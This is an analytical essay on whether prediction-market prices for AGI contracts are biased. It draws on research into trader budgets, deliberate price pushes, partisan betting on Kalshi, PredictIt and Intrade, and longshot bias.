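Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat Manski's case as an extreme. They tried several other degrees of caution and found that the price was typically within about a point of the mean belief when beliefs spanned 10 points. Traders who were less cautious than those in the log model pushed prices toward 50%, and more cautious traders pushed them toward 0% or 100%.

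This is less reassuring for AGI than for most subjects. The gap between price and mean belief grew as beliefs spread out, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that their result may not hold when traders split into two groups with very different beliefs, as they may well do on AGI. Hobbyists could also behave more like Manski's traders than like cautious investors. Someone who deposits $50 for fun may be willing to put all of it on one contract, because $50 is a tiny part of their wealth.

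Under Manski's assumptions, traders' mean belief, weighted by budget, can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*² when the Yes price is *p*. A price of 12 cents is compatible with a mean of about 1% to 23%, and a price of 60 cents with a mean of 36% to 84%.

Traders may also change their minds when they see the price. Manski shows that his result still holds if they move only part of the way toward it, because each trader stays on the same side of the price. In the log model, the price depends on who moves. If the skeptics in the example moved halfway toward the price and the believers didn't move, the skeptics' money would count for half as much and the price would rise from 43% to 50%. Believers or skeptics who don't move therefore have more influence than their money alone would give them when others defer to the market.

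### How much neutral money is enough?

Forsythe and colleagues attributed Iowa's accurate prices to unbiased traders who keep trading near the right price. This explanation, known as the marginal-trader hypothesis, is a reason for optimism, but it requires a "sufficient number" of such traders. Forsythe and colleagues believed the 1988 market had enough of them to predict George Bush's margin of victory to within one percentage point, with only $4,967 invested in total. They did not say what number would be sufficient in general.

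If traders are cautious, the price-error formula implies that neutral money only dilutes the other traders' error. In the AGI example, halving the error would take $9,000 of neutral money, as much as the believers and skeptics have together. Reducing it to five points would take $15,000, and reducing it to one point would take $111,000. If the neutral traders were instead risk-neutral, like everyone else in Manski's model, $11,000 would bring the price to exactly 30%, because they would keep buying No contracts against the believers until the price was no longer too high.

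These sums are modest by the standards of finance, but the people who have the money must also be willing to trade. In the log model, the trader with $100,000 ends up putting about $3,500 into No at 69 cents. Those contracts are worth 70 cents on average, so the expected profit is about $57. A shrewder trader would buy fewer contracts, leaving Yes at 36%, for an expected profit of about $170, the most possible at a single price. That is too little for a professional trader to research AGI. Several neutral traders competing with each other would push the price closer to 30%, but they would have even less profit to share.

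Hobbyists might take the other side of a one-sided group's trades without expecting a profit. Wolfers and Zitzewitz sketch a market in which people trade mainly for "action" and want to lose as little as possible. These traders will take either side as long as the price looks fair. If fans crowd onto one side, as they do when betting on the Boston Red Sox, the price stays fair only if enough of these traders or profit-seekers take the other side.

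But they need some idea of what a fair price is. The traders in Iowa could read the polls, while a hobbyist who wants to take the unpopular side of an AGI contract has no comparable guide and may give up because the believers could be right.

### When a mispricing grows

A neutral trader who is right about the probability can still lose money before the contract resolves. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) models this risk in the stock market. Noise traders trade on signals that contain no information, and the risk is that their opinions will become more extreme before they return to normal.

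The model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever. One always costs $1. The other is in fixed supply, so its price depends on what people will pay. Sophisticated investors know that the two are equally valuable, but each of them invests for only one period and then has to sell to the next generation. If the noise traders are gloomier by then, an investor who bought at a discount will have to sell at a bigger discount. The noise traders' moods are the only risk in the model, but they lead sophisticated investors to keep their bets small, so the two assets can trade at different prices.

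In the AGI example, a trader who buys No at 57 cents gets a contract worth 70 cents. If a popular new model then excites the believers and Yes climbs to 60 cents, No falls to 40 and the trader has a paper loss of about 30%, even if the true probability hasn't changed. Traders who can hold until the deadline can ignore this loss, but others may have to sell early because their firm judges them every quarter or their family needs the money.

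Unlike De Long and colleagues' asset, an AGI contract has a deadline. They note that their basic result would fail if the final payoff were certain, because everyone would bet without limit on what they took to be a sure profit. The result still holds with a known end date if the payoff is uncertain, as it is for AGI. They also note that investors can buy cheaply and wait if their horizons are long compared with how long the noise traders' moods last. Most traders could do that over a month, but it is much harder with a contract that runs to 2030.

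Traders with the least at stake may be best able to ignore a temporary loss. Polymarket traders pay for their positions in full, so a price move alone can't force them to sell, and someone with $20 in No can forget about it for three years. But $20 bets won't do much to correct a price that is far off for a long time.

De Long and colleagues also found that noise traders can earn more than sophisticated investors, which would let them stay in the market. This probably doesn't carry over to prediction markets, because it depends on noise traders holding more of an asset that pays a premium for its risk, and traders in a prediction market can win only from one another. Believers who consistently pay too much should lose on average, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that prices may improve as money moves to people with better judgment. But a believer who overpays for "AGI before 2030" may not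 see the final loss until 2030, and can keep buying in the meantime.

### A rich minority in a simulated market

Smart, Mark and colleagues (*Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, 2026) simulated an election market with 100 ordinary agents and one very rich trader, or whale. Each ordinary agent started with between $100 and $1,000. In each of 100 rounds, these agents received a noisy signal of the contract's true value, updated their beliefs and placed orders. The whale valued the contract at 60 cents throughout, although the expected true value was 50. Smart and colleagues varied the whale's share of all the money and ran 100 simulations at each level.

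They also derived a formula for the error once the price has settled:

error = whale's share of the money × whale's own error

This is Crane and Strumpf's formula for the case in which everyone else is right on average. It matched the simulations when the whale had half the money. A group of like-minded people would have the same effect as a whale. Suppose believers at 60% had $6,000 and the only other traders, neutral ones at 30%, had $9,000. The believers would hold 40% of the money, so the price would be too high by 40% of the 30-point gap, which puts it at 42%.

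In the simulations, the whale needed about 40% of the money to cause what Smart and colleagues call meaningful error. This shouldn't be taken as a safety threshold, because the formula has no cutoff. A whale that was off by 10 points would shift the price by two points with 20% of the money and by four with 40%. The smaller shift was probably harder to see among the random movements. Believers who were off by 30 points would need only about 13% of the money to shift the price by four points.

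The whale's effect faded over time, but it lasted longer when the other agents were slow to accept new information. Smart and colleagues also let agents base part of their valuation on the market price, which they call herding. Small or moderate herding made little difference to the recovery. When agents relied entirely on the price, the error shrank more slowly and the price began to oscillate. Well-informed agents earned more when the whale was present.

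The simulated market had an advantage over an AGI market. Its agents received a new signal every round, and the signals were right on average, so they kept moving the price back toward the truth. AGI traders get news about models and companies, but they have to decide for themselves what it implies about an announcement in 2029. Even in the simulation, the price no longer tracked the truth when agents almost ignored new signals or when all of them misread the signals in the same direction. An AGI market may be closer to those cases than to the simulation's standard case.

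### What happened when researchers pushed prices at random

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether real traders correct a meaningless price change. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they ran an experiment on 817 Manifold markets, assigning each at random to one of three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price had risen by five percentage points, in another they bought No until it had fallen by five, and in the third they did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60.

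Random purchases contain no information about the outcome, so if traders had fully corrected them, the average gap between the Yes and No groups would have fallen from 10 points to zero. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, although none of the bets had cost more than 200 mana, then worth $2. The 60-day figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points.

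Their explanation is that traders have limited money and defer to the price. They simulated a market of 11 cautious traders and made a purchase that pushed the price from 50% to 55%. After trading settled, the price had moved only about 40% of the way back, because the traders had too little money to undo the purchase completely. The simulated traders reversed less of the move when they also treated the price as evidence, and none of it when they trusted the price completely. On Manifold, other users couldn't tell that a purchase was random, and a five-point move could easily have come from someone who knew something.

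Some markets resisted better than others. The table shows how much of the push had disappeared after a week.

| Characteristic | Markets with more of it | Markets with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and Rasooly and Rozzi caution that active markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. The pattern still makes sense, because a second forecast gives traders something to compare the price with, and a wrong price can't be corrected unless someone trades.

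Manifold's AGI questions have some of the features that helped prices recover in the experiment. They have hundreds of traders, compared with an average of 27 in the experimental markets, and people can compare their prices with forecasts on Metaculus. In the quarter of the experimental markets with the most traders, 37% of the push to the price disappeared within a week.

Distant deadlines, however, probably make prices easier to manipulate, because traders must wait longer for a reward. Rasooly and Rozzi left out every market that would not resolve by the end of 2025, partly because they thought more distant questions, such as those that resolve in 2030, might be easier to manipulate. They did not test this.

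Play money doesn't seem to be the main reason the pushes lasted. While Manifold was trying out cash prizes, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment with four-point pushes in 110 of its cash markets, spending an average of $15.72 per market. The results were similar. In markets with recent trading, the correction was 43%, compared with 51% for play money. Manifold closed the cash markets before the experiment had finished, so only six days of prices are available for the full sample.

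After a purchase, the price might recover faster on an order book like Polymarket's than with Manifold's automated market maker. On Manifold, the price stays at its new level until someone trades against it. On Polymarket, a market maker who thinks the purchase carried no new information can offer more contracts at the old price, which restores the quote without another trade. This would help only if the market maker had enough money and some reason to think the old price was right.

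Rasooly and Rozzi bet only once in each market. They think someone who bet repeatedly and varied the amounts could have moved prices further. Committed believers might do much the same without meaning to manipulate the price, by buying more each time a skeptic pushed it back down.

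## What do markets with identified traders show?

To estimate how far a group of traders moves a price, we need to know who they are, which side they take and how much money they bet. Nobody has published this information for an AGI contract, and the closest data come from election markets. Crane and Strumpf obtained Kalshi's records on nearly 200,000 people who traded on the 2024 US election. The records have no names, but the researchers could link each person's trades to an age and a home zip code.

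### Kalshi's crowd in 2024

Kalshi began listing election contracts on October 4, a month before the vote. Traders bought $338 million of them by election day, 63% of that in the last five days. Men made up about 86% of traders and 97% of volume, though the researchers had to infer sex. Just over half of the traders were under 30, compared with a fifth of voting-age citizens.

Prediction markets gave Donald Trump better odds than poll-based models did in fall 2024, and critics blamed an unrepresentative crowd. A mostly male crowd might be expected to lean toward Trump, since men favored him 55% to 43%. But Kalshi's money came mostly from big cities. Weighted by trading volume, the Republican vote share in traders' home zip codes was 28%, compared with 49% for the population, a selection gap of about 22 points in Kamala Harris's favor. The traders' demographics could therefore have been used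 to predict a bias in either direction.

Traders in fact put about 60% of their money on Republican positions, but the side they took varied with how often they traded.

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of volume | Share of presidential money on Harris | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 73% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 44% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 41% | −9.5% |
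| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 32% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 37% | +1.5% |

As a group, people who made a single trade lost 56 cents per dollar traded, including fees. The prices they paid implied a 44% chance of winning, but they won 27.5% of the time.

Crane and Strumpf think a taste for longshots explains one-trade users' bets at least as well as political expression does. Harris contracts cost about 40 cents for most of the period, so they may have attracted people who wanted a bigger prize as well as people backing their favorite candidate. Even in zip codes that voted more than 75% Republican, one-trade users put slightly less than half of their money on Republicans.

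The table may also overstate how skilled frequent traders were. Someone whose first bet goes badly may give up, and so stay in the top row. About half of the difference in returns came from which side people had taken in an election that Trump won. Active traders also buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly, which raises their volume and pulls their return toward zero.

### Guessing politics from a zip code

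Kalshi doesn't know how its customers vote, so Crane and Strumpf inferred traders' politics from where they lived. They matched 2024 precinct results to zip codes and counted each trader as part Republican and part Democrat. A trader in a place that voted 80% for Trump and 20% for Harris counts as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. They then averaged the share of money that traders put on Republican positions twice, once weighted by the Republican fractions and once by the Democratic ones. The partisan gap is the difference between the two averages.

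This method understates how much individuals differ. Suppose two people bet $100 each. The one in an 80% Republican area puts $70 on Trump, and the one in a 20% Republican area puts $50 on him. Weighting their bets by each area's party shares gives a Republican average of 66% and a Democratic average of 54%, a gap of 12 points, even though the two people are 20 points apart. Crane and Strumpf therefore also compared traders directly in zip codes that voted more than 75% for one party.

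| Trades made | Gap by dollars, all zip codes | Gap by head count, all zip codes | Gap by dollars, lopsided zip codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 points | 8.3 | 31.4 |
| 2–10 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 37.2 |
| 11–100 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| More than 100 | −0.2 | 5.6 | −2.5 |

Casual traders leaned toward the party their neighbors supported. Among people who made more than 100 trades, this lean disappeared when traders were weighted by dollars, but not when each person counted once. This means many frequent traders still leaned with their neighbors, but those with the most money didn't.

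The zeros in the bottom row are imprecise. In the lopsided zip codes, the margin of error for frequent traders is roughly 12 points either way. In a regression that also accounts for age and sex, the estimated difference between frequent traders in an entirely Republican zip code and those in an entirely Democratic one is 8 points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 24. Traders with ten trades or fewer differed by more than 50 points on the same measure. The frequent traders were clearly less partisan, but they may still have had a moderate lean.

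Most of the frequent traders' volume came from people who held both sides of a contract. Crane and Strumpf count traders in this group if at least 10% of their presidential money was on their smaller side. The group had no partisan gap. Frequent traders who stuck to one side had a gap of 4.8 points, which rose to 20 points in the lopsided zip codes. One-sided traders could therefore trade hundreds of times and still lean toward the local party.

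A market maker's position depends partly on what other people want to sell, so its lack of a partisan lean is not surprising. Whether market makers correct a one-sided crowd or adjust to it matters more, and that depends on whether they have an independent estimate of the right price. In 2024, they could look at polls, several forecasting models and prices on other exchanges.

Casual traders also had more weight than their share of volume suggests. Traders with more than 100 trades made up 93% of volume, but volume counts both purchases and sales. Crane and Strumpf use only purchases to measure which way people bet, because purchases show where they committed new money. Their totals imply that people with 100 trades or fewer supplied 37% of the purchase money in markets with a clear partisan side, and 45% in the two main presidential contracts.

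However, the main result doesn't depend on the 93%. Across all traders, the dollar-weighted gap was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Kalshi's unusual geography had little effect on which side its traders took overall.

### Was the price right?

Crane and Strumpf also cite accuracy as evidence, measured by Brier scores (squared forecasting errors, so lower is better). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over the last month of the presidential race, Kalshi's daily scores averaged 0.185, while the three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

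Those scores are weak evidence about bias. Kalshi gave Trump about a 57% chance on average, which corresponds to a score of about 0.185 (0.43 squared). The models gave him about 50% and scored about 0.25. A market at 90% would have scored 0.01, even if its traders were confident only because they liked Trump. If Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.32 and done worse than all three models. Kalshi also did well in state and Senate races, but one national swing affected many of them at once.

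Early election markets are better evidence that an unrepresentative group of bettors can set accurate prices. New York newspapers printed the names of people who bet on the 1900 presidential election, and Crane and Strumpf found 80 of them in that year's census. All were men, their median age was 41, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. New York's betting markets favored the eventual winner in all but one presidential election from 1884 to 1940. But nobody has compared those bettors' positions with their politics, so we don't know whether they were unbiased or their biases canceled out.

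Crane and Strumpf acknowledge several limits of the Kalshi data. The data cover only the final month of one election, when forecasts are most accurate. The study infers traders' sex and politics instead of observing them. Traders on other markets may also have set the price, since Kalshi's closely tracked those of Polymarket, the British exchange Betfair and the bookmakers. A trader who bought on Kalshi whenever it was cheaper than Polymarket would have pushed Kalshi's price toward Polymarket's, including any bias in it. The data show that the makeup of Kalshi's traders did not distort its price, but not who worked out what that price should be.

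The limit to the final month is a particular problem for AGI contracts. Nearly two-thirds of Kalshi's election money arrived in the last five days, when traders had only a short wait for a payout. A contract that expires in 2030 may go years without that kind of trading.

### The exchange with an $850 limit

Crane and Strumpf studied 962 people who bought shares in the 2016 market on Trump against Hillary Clinton at PredictIt, a US exchange that capped each trader's investment at $850 per contract. Some of these traders had a party registration on record. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, while registered Democrats put 36% on him.

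This gap is three times as large as the 7-point gap among Kalshi's casual traders, but the two aren't directly comparable, because PredictIt's data record each person's own party, while Kalshi's figure comes from zip codes that mix supporters of both parties. Zip codes dominated by one party allow a fairer comparison, and there Kalshi's least active traders were 31 to 37 points apart. PredictIt's users may therefore have been no more partisan than Kalshi's casual traders. The bigger difference is that Kalshi also had frequent traders with a lot of money and no detectable partisan lean.

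Crane and Strumpf attribute the contrast to PredictIt's investment limit. If nobody can invest more than $850, a person with a better forecast has little more influence than an enthusiast with the same sum. This is plausible, and it follows if the price is an average of traders' beliefs weighted by money. But PredictIt was also smaller and drew a politically active crowd, and its data cover the whole campaign instead of the last month.

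The sample is also small, with only 178 Democrats and 61 Republicans whose party registration was on record. Together they bought just over a fifth of the shares. After accounting for age, sex and donations, nearly all of the gap came from Democrats avoiding Trump. Registered Republicans were only two points more likely to back him than traders with no major party on record.

PredictIt still had the cap in 2024. Its price for Trump averaged 53% over the final month, above the poll-based models but below the exchanges without a cap, which ranged from 57% to 60%. We'd expect this if the cap kept out better-informed traders' money, but also if traders on the uncapped exchanges were biased toward Trump and got lucky.

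### Twenty-four House races

Six days before the 2024 election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 seats in the House of Representatives. They drew $236,000, just under $10,000 per seat. Kalshi's prices had a Brier score of 0.241, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. The polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 over the same days and did better in 20 of the 24 districts.

Crane and Strumpf tested a rule of buying one contract a day in each district, on whichever side was priced below FiveThirtyEight's forecast. Before fees, the rule would have earned 58 cents per dollar staked. The same rule would have lost 92 cents per dollar in the national presidential race and earned only 5 cents in the Senate races. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were freely available, so the district prices failed to reflect public information.

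The most likely reason is that few people thought it was worth their time. Kalshi's Senate contracts drew $10.1 million across 19 races, about 50 times as much per race, and their score of 0.090 was slightly better than FiveThirtyEight's 0.094. A single contract on control of the House drew $424,000 and scored 0.264, which was worse than a coin toss and worse than FiveThirtyEight's 0.233.

Crane and Strumpf caution that the sample is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from that of a bad week. Close House races often go to the same party, so the 24 districts provide far fewer than 24 independent tests. Polymarket listed 16 of the same seats and did no better than Kalshi.

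The House results also don't show that partisans distorted the price. The study doesn't break down the traders in these contracts separately, so we can't tell whether they were mostly one side's supporters or a handful of people with very little information. If believers are buying too much Yes in an AGI contract, a reader should estimate a probability below the price, but if the traders are merely uninformed, the price could be wrong in either direction.

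### One Romney buyer

A single person can also make a market one-sided. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential election. The market ran for almost two years, long enough to count as long-dated. Their data covered 6,300 accounts, identified only by number.

In the 2012 US presidential election, one Intrade account supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Mitt Romney there, and a third of the money bet on him in the last two weeks. It lost $6.9 million. For the last few months of the campaign, Barack Obama's contract was between 5 and 10 percentage points cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair, which offered nearly the same bet.

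The account's effect was easiest to see on election day. The account placed very large standing orders to buy Romney at around 30% and sell Obama at around 70%. Other traders kept trading against those orders as news came in, and the account spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold the price in place. At 9 p.m. the account stopped, and Obama's price quickly jumped to the level on Betfair. About an hour later the account returned, and the gap between the two exchanges reopened.

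The Romney buyer on Intrade is a difficult case for the marginal-trader hypothesis, which attributes accurate prices to unbiased people who leave orders near the market price. The Romney buyer left such orders too, and a biased trader with enough money can do so for months.

Rothschild and Sethi considered several motives. A buyer who simply thought Romney would win could have bet more cheaply on Betfair, although Americans found it hard to use. The buyer might have been hedging investments in the stock market, but stocks didn't fall on good news for Obama, as this would require. They think it more likely that the buyer wanted to make Romney's chances look better to encourage donors and voters, but they couldn't rule out that the buyer sincerely believed Romney would win.

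A similar case in 2024 shows why that caution was sensible. One trader used several Polymarket accounts to build a position on Trump reported at more than $30 million. According to Crane and Strumpf, Sethi suggested to a newspaper that this might be manipulation, then withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's during the final month, but the researchers did not try to estimate how much of that gap came from this trader.

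Most of Intrade's other traders were one-sided too. Of the accounts that traded Obama or Romney, 87% never switched sides, and they made up 32% of the volume. Another 7% strongly favored one candidate and made up 37% of the volume. Only 6% of accounts, with 15% of the volume, were willing to bet either way. Automated traders exploiting small price differences made up the rest of the volume. Some of this one-sidedness was unavoidable, because about one account in eight made only one trade.

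Rothschild and Sethi explain how prices can follow the news even if nobody changes sides. After a good poll for Obama, his supporters bid up the price until Romney's supporters are willing to sell them more contracts. Both groups end up with larger bets on their original candidates. So prices in a market of committed believers and skeptics can still move in a sensible direction when a new AI model comes out. Whether the price settles at the right level depends on how much money each group has.

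Never switching sides is also weak evidence of partisan loyalty, because a trader with a firm forecast may never see a price that justifies a switch. Rothschild and Sethi could not observe traders' politics, so they couldn't tell a partisan from someone with a firm forecast.

### Fans who won't bet against their team

A field experiment with soccer fans separated those two motives. Donkor, Götte and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Identity*, gave people money to bet on English Premier League matches, some involving their favorite team and some not. About 2,400 people in Kenya and the UK placed nearly 40,000 bets, according to *What Soccer Fans Can Teach Us About Making Irrational Decisions* (Murray, 2024). The researchers paid out on randomly selected matches. They also measured how likely the fans thought each team was to win, so they could compare beliefs with bets.

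Fans bet 20% more on their own teams than on neutral ones. They also overestimated their teams' chances by 10% to 18%, and they kept doing so when the researchers showed them professional oddsmakers' forecasts. But optimism explained only 30% to 44% of the extra betting. The rest came from reluctance to bet against their own team, even when that bet had a higher expected return. Fans acted as if a dollar won from their team's defeat were worth 73 to 83 cents.

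The aversion grew stronger when a team was playing badly, which suggests that losses don't necessarily make loyal bettors more neutral, at least in the short run. The loss in welfare was 0.5% to 2.7% of the betting budget, according to a summary from UniDistance, the Swiss university where one of the researchers works. That modest loss may help explain why bettors put up with it.

Some people won't bet against their own side. *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2016) reports that more than 45% of college sports fans in two experiments turned down a free, real $5 bet against their team. The researchers found the same reluctance among supporters of US presidential candidates. Comparing the bet to insurance didn't make people more willing to take it, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*.

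On PredictIt, by contrast, the share of purchases that went to Trump was 31 percentage points higher among people who had donated to Clinton than among otherwise similar traders. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as hedging by people who feared a Trump victory. Donors who open an account on a betting exchange may be unusually comfortable betting against their own side. The soccer fans were recruited and given a budget, so they probably include many people who would never have chosen to bet on a rival.

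### Do AI traders behave like these groups?

AGI markets are much closer in size to the House contracts than to Kalshi's presidential market. Polymarket's AGI contract, on an OpenAI announcement, had drawn $78,000 by June 2026, about eight times as much as the average House seat. But the average House seat drew its total in six days, or about $1,600 a day, compared with $345 a day for the AGI contract. If $1,600 a day in trading wasn't enough to get traders to look up a free forecast, $345 a day is unlikely to get them to do original research on AGI.

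A thin order book also limits how much a well-informed trader can bet, somewhat like PredictIt's limit. With about $9,000 on offer across both sides, someone with an excellent forecast and $1 million can't use most of the money. But PredictIt's rule also stopped enthusiasts from spending heavily. On Polymarket, a determined believer or skeptic can keep buying at worse and worse prices, as the Romney buyer did on Intrade, and would need far less than $6.9 million to hold the price.

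The AGI contract's market maker resembles Kalshi's frequent traders on a much smaller scale, but there's no sign that it had its own estimate of when OpenAI would make an announcement. If other traders' excitement raised the usual price from 12 cents to 20, the account could make the same profit by buying at 20 and selling at 21. Kalshi's market makers could check their prices against polls and other exchanges. AGI traders have Metaculus forecasts and contracts elsewhere, but these often use different definitions of AGI.

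Some of the 504 wallets in the AGI contract may belong to people who trade constantly in other markets, so a wallet with three AGI trades doesn't necessarily belong to a casual trader. The table places Kalshi's traders according to their trading across all election contracts, and a researcher could similarly count each wallet's trades across the whole site. If most of the AGI money came from wallets with thousands of trades, the comparison with House contracts would look too pessimistic.

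The method researchers used to identify bias in election markets is harder to apply to AI markets. Party registration is useful because wanting a candidate to win is different from thinking the candidate will win. The obvious groups in AI are people who expect AGI soon and people who don't, but these groups are defined by their forecasts. Finding that people who expect AGI soon buy Yes would show only that people bet on what they think. To test for allegiance, a researcher would need information such as a trader's employer, investments or hopes for the technology, collected separately from when they expect AGI.

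Even then, a trait such as working at an AI company may reflect knowledge as well as loyalty. The Kalshi data show a mild version of this problem. Traders' bets were more closely related to how far their zip codes had moved toward Trump since 2020 than to how Republican those places had long been. Traders might have noticed their neighbors changing their minds, which would be useful information. Crane and Strumpf think it more likely that casual Trump buyers simply lived in those places, because frequent traders didn't show the pattern.

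If loyalty to a view about AI worked like loyalty to a soccer team, its effect at low prices might be small. Suppose a skeptic values winnings from an AGI announcement at 80 cents on the dollar. With Yes at 12 cents, the skeptic would buy Yes only if they thought the chance was above about 14.6%. A believer with the same aversion to betting on No would buy No only if they thought the chance was below about 9.8%. At 50 cents, the aversion would move each threshold by more than five points from the price. These figures leave out overoptimism, which also affected the fans. People also switch sides on AI more easily than they switch teams. Matthew Barnett, for example, bet against rapid progress in 2022 and for it less than a year later.

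It also takes much longer to find out whether traders in long-dated AI markets were wrong. Kalshi users who made only one trade lost 56% of their money within about a month, but this became clear only after the election result. That single result couldn't show whether frequent traders who stuck to one side were skilled or were lucky to have picked Trump. They paid prices implying a 51% chance of winning and won about 60% of the time. A contract on AGI before 2030 may not resolve until the end of 2029. Contracts with earlier deadlines won't add much evidence, because a single delay in the technology would make Yes lose on several of them.

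Short-dated AI markets could provide a partial check much sooner. Some Polymarket wallets may have bet on dozens of resolved questions about model releases and rankings. A researcher could see whether wallets holding Yes on AGI tended to overestimate the pace of progress on those questions, and whether wallets holding No tended to underestimate it. A good record of predicting next month's best model wouldn't prove that a trader can predict AGI, but a long record of losing bets on the same side would be a reason to distrust that trader's influence on the AGI price.

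## Are AGI prices pushed in a predictable direction?

Nobody can yet sort the holders of AGI contracts by type. But each type's motives imply which way it would move prices, and we can check whether the prices look too high or too low. The table lists the main ways traders might push the price of Yes away from the true probability.

| Push | Effect on the price of Yes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
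| Believers outweigh skeptics | Raises it | People who expect AGI too soon bring more money than people who expect it too late |
| Longshot buying | Raises it below 50 cents, lowers it above | Traders overpay for whichever side is cheap |
| A taste for Yes | Raises it at any price | Traders would rather bet that something will happen than that it won't |
| Skeptics selling to believers | Lowers it | Skeptics keep buying No after the price has become fair |
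| Buying No for a safe return | Lowers it | The buyers ignore or underrate the chance of losing |
| The long wait | Moves it toward 50 cents | Waiting deters buyers of the more expensive side most |

Longshot buying inflates the price of Yes only when Yes is unlikely, as with an OpenAI announcement by the end of 2026. On Kalshi's contract on any company achieving AGI before 2030, Yes cost 71 cents in mid-2026. No was therefore the longshot, and longshot buying would make the price of Yes too low.

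The arguments that traders push the price of Yes too low rely on fairly strong assumptions. A skeptic who buys No because Yes is overpriced is correcting the price, and biases it only by continuing to buy once Yes is below its fair value. The same applies to people who buy No for a safe return. Suppose they are certain that OpenAI will announce nothing this year and could earn 2% elsewhere over the remaining six months. They would pay up to 98 cents for No, and with enough money they would hold Yes at 2 cents whatever its real chance. Yes cost 12 cents on Polymarket in June, so either these buyers had far too little money to do this or they were not that certain.

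### Longshot bias on the exchanges

Longshot bias has the most supporting data. Becker's 2026 study of 72.1 million Kalshi trades found that contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, so buyers who held them to the end would have lost about 16% of their stake on average. Yet the price was only 0.8 percentage points too high, which hardly matters to someone who reads it as a probability.

On Polymarket, the result depends on how one averages. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, compared prices with outcomes for about 561 million purchases between November 2022 and March 2026. They counted any Yes or No purchase below 10 cents as a longshot and calculated what it would have earned if held until the market resolved.

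| What counts equally | Average return on longshots | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Every contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

Polymarket groups related contracts under a heading it calls an event. For example, an event about which company will have the best AI model can have one contract per company, and nearly all of them must lose. Events with many contracts tended to have worse longshot returns, and they dominate the average across contracts. When each event counts once, the bias reverses. An AGI announcement contract isn't part of a long list of rival outcomes, so the average across events may be as good a guide to it as the other two.

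In Tech, the category closest to AI, longshots lost 20.7% when contracts were weighted equally, with an interval of −35.7% to −5.6%. They lost 18.9% when contracts were weighted by dollars, but that interval includes zero. The sample has 3,656 resolved Tech contracts, and only a handful can be about AGI. It also excludes contracts that had not resolved by March 2026, which removes long-dated contracts more often than short-dated ones.

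We can't infer from even a 20% loss how far the price is from the true probability. Across the whole site, counting every contract equally, cheap contracts paid out slightly more often than their prices implied, by 0.24 percentage points, yet they lost money on average. Suppose half the contracts cost 1 cent and win 0.5% of the time, while the other half cost 9 cents and win 10% of the time. The average price is a quarter of a point too low, but the average return is −19%, because buyers of the 1-cent contracts lose half their money on an error of only half a point. The return matters to traders, but someone quoting an AGI price in an article needs to know the error in points.

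The bias doesn't seem to come from a fixed group of bad bettors. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked at the tenth of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, but their returns were about the same as other longshot buyers'. Experienced accounts also lost money on longshots, as did buyers who left their own offers in the book instead of accepting someone else's. Looking for novices may therefore be no way to find the longshot buyers in an AGI contract.

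The same data count against the idea that people who buy No for a safe return push Yes too low. Tech purchases at 90 cents or more earned about 0.8%, so buyers of near-certain outcomes were still paying slightly less than those outcomes were worth. (The return takes no account of the wait, and 0.8% would be a poor reward for a year.)

Sometimes a longshot stays overpriced because betting against it is inconvenient. In February 2021, traders on Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 6% chance of being president again by the end of March. Scott Alexander tried to bet against it, but two days later his money still had not reached the exchange, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). Traders can fund an account more easily now, but correcting a small error in a thinly traded AGI contract may still not be worth the trouble.

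### Correcting AGI prices for the wait

Prices seem to get worse as the wait gets longer. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measured this with 58.7 million Kalshi trades in six subjects. Its method estimates a number *b* that links the price to how often contracts at that price win:

log odds of winning = *a* + *b* × log odds implied by the price

When *a* is zero and *b* is 1, the price is right. When *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, which makes longshots too expensive and favorites too cheap. Averaged across subjects and trade sizes, *b* was 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 more than a month before the close. In that earlier period, it was 1.73 in politics and 1.36 in cryptocurrency, but 0.96 in entertainment.

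None of the six subjects is AI. The table shows what some AGI prices from around June 2026 would become if AGI contracts behaved like the average of all subjects, like politics, or like entertainment, with *a* set to zero.

| Contract | Price of Yes | Corrected, average of subjects | Corrected, politics | Corrected, entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI by end of 2026 (Polymarket) | 12% | 7% | 3% | 13% |
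| OpenAI achieves AGI before 2030 (Kalshi) | 44% | 42% | 40% | 44% |
| Any company achieves AGI before 2030 (Kalshi) | 71% | 77% | 82% | 70% |

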